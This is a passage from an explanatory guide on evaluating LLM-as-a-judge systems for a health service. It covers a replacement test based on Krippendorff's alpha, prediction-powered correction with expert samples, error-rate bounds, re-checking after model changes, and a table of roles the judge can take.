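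The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, swaps one of the three for the LLM's rating, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The LLM passes if the test can rule out, at the 5 percent level, that the swap increases disagreement by more than a tenth. For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the test must rule out a fall in alpha of more than 0.04, to below 0.56.

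Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 percent) with the default instructions and in 95 (47 percent) with each model's best instructions. All the models tested passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion. About 100 items were often enough.

One of their datasets, a set of small photographs, also had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, and here they were right in 94 percent of cases. But a judge that avoided an error shared by all the experts could fail either test for disagreeing with them.

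Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when the experts' alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answered at random started to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. This rules out using the test on the three psychiatrists' ratings of chatbots' boundaries, which had a negative alpha. When experts are split into two camps, a judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger one. If the health service wants both camps represented, it should run the test separately on each.

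### Step 5: Correct the judge with a sample of expert ratings

If the health service wants to know what share of the 2,000 plans is acceptable, it can still use a judge that fails the replacement test. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the share from the judge's verdicts on all the plans, and corrects that estimate using experts' verdicts on a random sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 70 percent of the 2,000 plans. On a random 200 of them, it accepts 66 percent and the experts accept 58 percent, so it is too lenient by 8 points. The corrected estimate is

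0.70 + (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.62

Starting from the experts' verdicts gives the same result. The experts accepted 58 percent of the sample, and the judge's verdicts suggest that the full set is 4 points better than the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 62 percent.

The correction removes the judge's average bias but may save the experts little time. Suppose the judge and the experts disagree on 40 of the 200 plans, with the judge more lenient on 28 and stricter on 12. The 95 percent margin of error is about 6.2 points with the correction, compared with 6.8 points for the experts' sample alone. The health service could have got the 6.2-point margin without the judge by having experts rate about 245 plans. Using the judge's verdicts alone would give a margin of only 2 points, but the estimate would probably be too high.

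A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the experts'. With this version, each expert rating is worth at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) ratings used without the judge, even if the judge supplies unlimited verdicts, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. That limit is 1.3 ratings at a correlation of 0.5, about 2 at 0.7, and 5.3 at 0.9.

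Dorner and colleagues proved a related limit for tasks with correct answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. This matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them.

The experts must rate a random sample of plans. If they rate only the plans that look interesting, the judge's bias on those plans may differ from its bias on the rest. The method corrects only the average, so a dangerous plan that the judge accepted stays accepted unless an expert reads it. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, the method also depends on the human ratings, so any distortion from forced choice carries over into the corrected figure.

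### Estimating errors without new expert ratings

Sometimes experts can't rate a new sample, but earlier tests give some idea of how often the judge makes mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes two error rates in its estimate: how often the judge accepts good outputs and how often it accepts bad ones. In the simplest version of this idea,

share of good plans = (share accepted − rate for bad plans) / (rate for good plans − rate for bad plans)

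Suppose the judge accepts 70 percent of all plans and 90 percent of good ones. If it accepts 20 percent of bad plans, the share of good plans is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 71 percent. If it accepts 40 percent of bad plans, the share is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 60 percent. An evaluator who knows only that the judge accepts between 20 and 40 percent of bad plans can therefore report that 60 to 71 percent of the plans are good. This assumes that the rates from earlier tests still apply, which they may not if the new plans contain different mistakes. The method in *Boundedly Bad Judges* can allow the rates to vary between groups of outputs, but the evaluator then has to know more about the judge.

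Other methods estimate the error rates from how often several judges agree. If three judges are equally accurate, with accuracy *a*, and make independent mistakes on yes/no questions, any two will agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 82 percent of the time, their accuracy is either 90 percent or 10 percent, and choosing 90 percent requires assuming that the judges do better than chance.

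The assumption that the judges make mistakes independently is harder to justify. If all three wrongly accept the same 20 percent of plans and judge the rest correctly, they always agree, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100 percent when the true figure is 80. LLM judges often share errors, so the health service should not rely on this method without checking it against at least some expert ratings.

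### Step 6: Check again when a model changes

The 8-point correction applies only to the plans on which the health service measured it. If a newer model writes more persuasive plans, the judge may be too lenient by 15 points, and subtracting 8 would make the new model look better than it is. The health service needs a new random sample of expert ratings whenever the model that writes the plans changes. A sample of 50 gives the correction a margin of error of about 12 points, so it will reveal only large changes.

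The judge model can also change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that replacing it would probably shift scores for single answers more than choices between two answers. To detect such shifts, the health service can keep a private set of plans that experts have already rated and run every new judge on it. This set can't replace the new sample, because it contains only old plans.

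Experts also become unavailable, which *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relies on human evaluators, names as one of its main limitations. Another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and adding newer models gets harder as the original experts move on to other work. A new panel should therefore also rate some of the old plans, so that the health service can tell a change in the raters from a change in the plans.

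### Choosing a role for the judge

The health service can use the judge differently for each criterion. It might let the judge decide alone whether a plan names a person responsible for every ward, but have the experts assess the links between the plan's parts.

A judge that fails the replacement test may still be useful for screening if it rarely misses a serious flaw and doesn't flag too many acceptable outputs. In the customer-service test, GPT-5.6 Sol, given the company's rules, caught every forbidden change, but it marked so many correct conversations as failures that people would still have had to review 51 out of 66. The health service can use seeded items to measure both kinds of error before it decides.

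| Role | When to choose it | What experts still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Replace** | The judge passes the replacement test on this criterion, does well on both clear and disputed plans, and makes no mistakes that would endanger patients | Rate a random sample after every change of model |
| **Assist** | The judge is too lenient or too strict, but its verdicts follow the experts' closely enough to save work, and the aim is an average over many plans | Rate a random sample to correct the average |
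| **Screen** | The judge catches nearly all serious flaws but also flags some good plans | Read every flagged plan and a random sample of the others |
| **Leave out** | The experts' alpha is below 0.2, the question depends on values, the judge misses serious flaws, or there are only a few plans | Rate every plan, and report any disagreement that remains |
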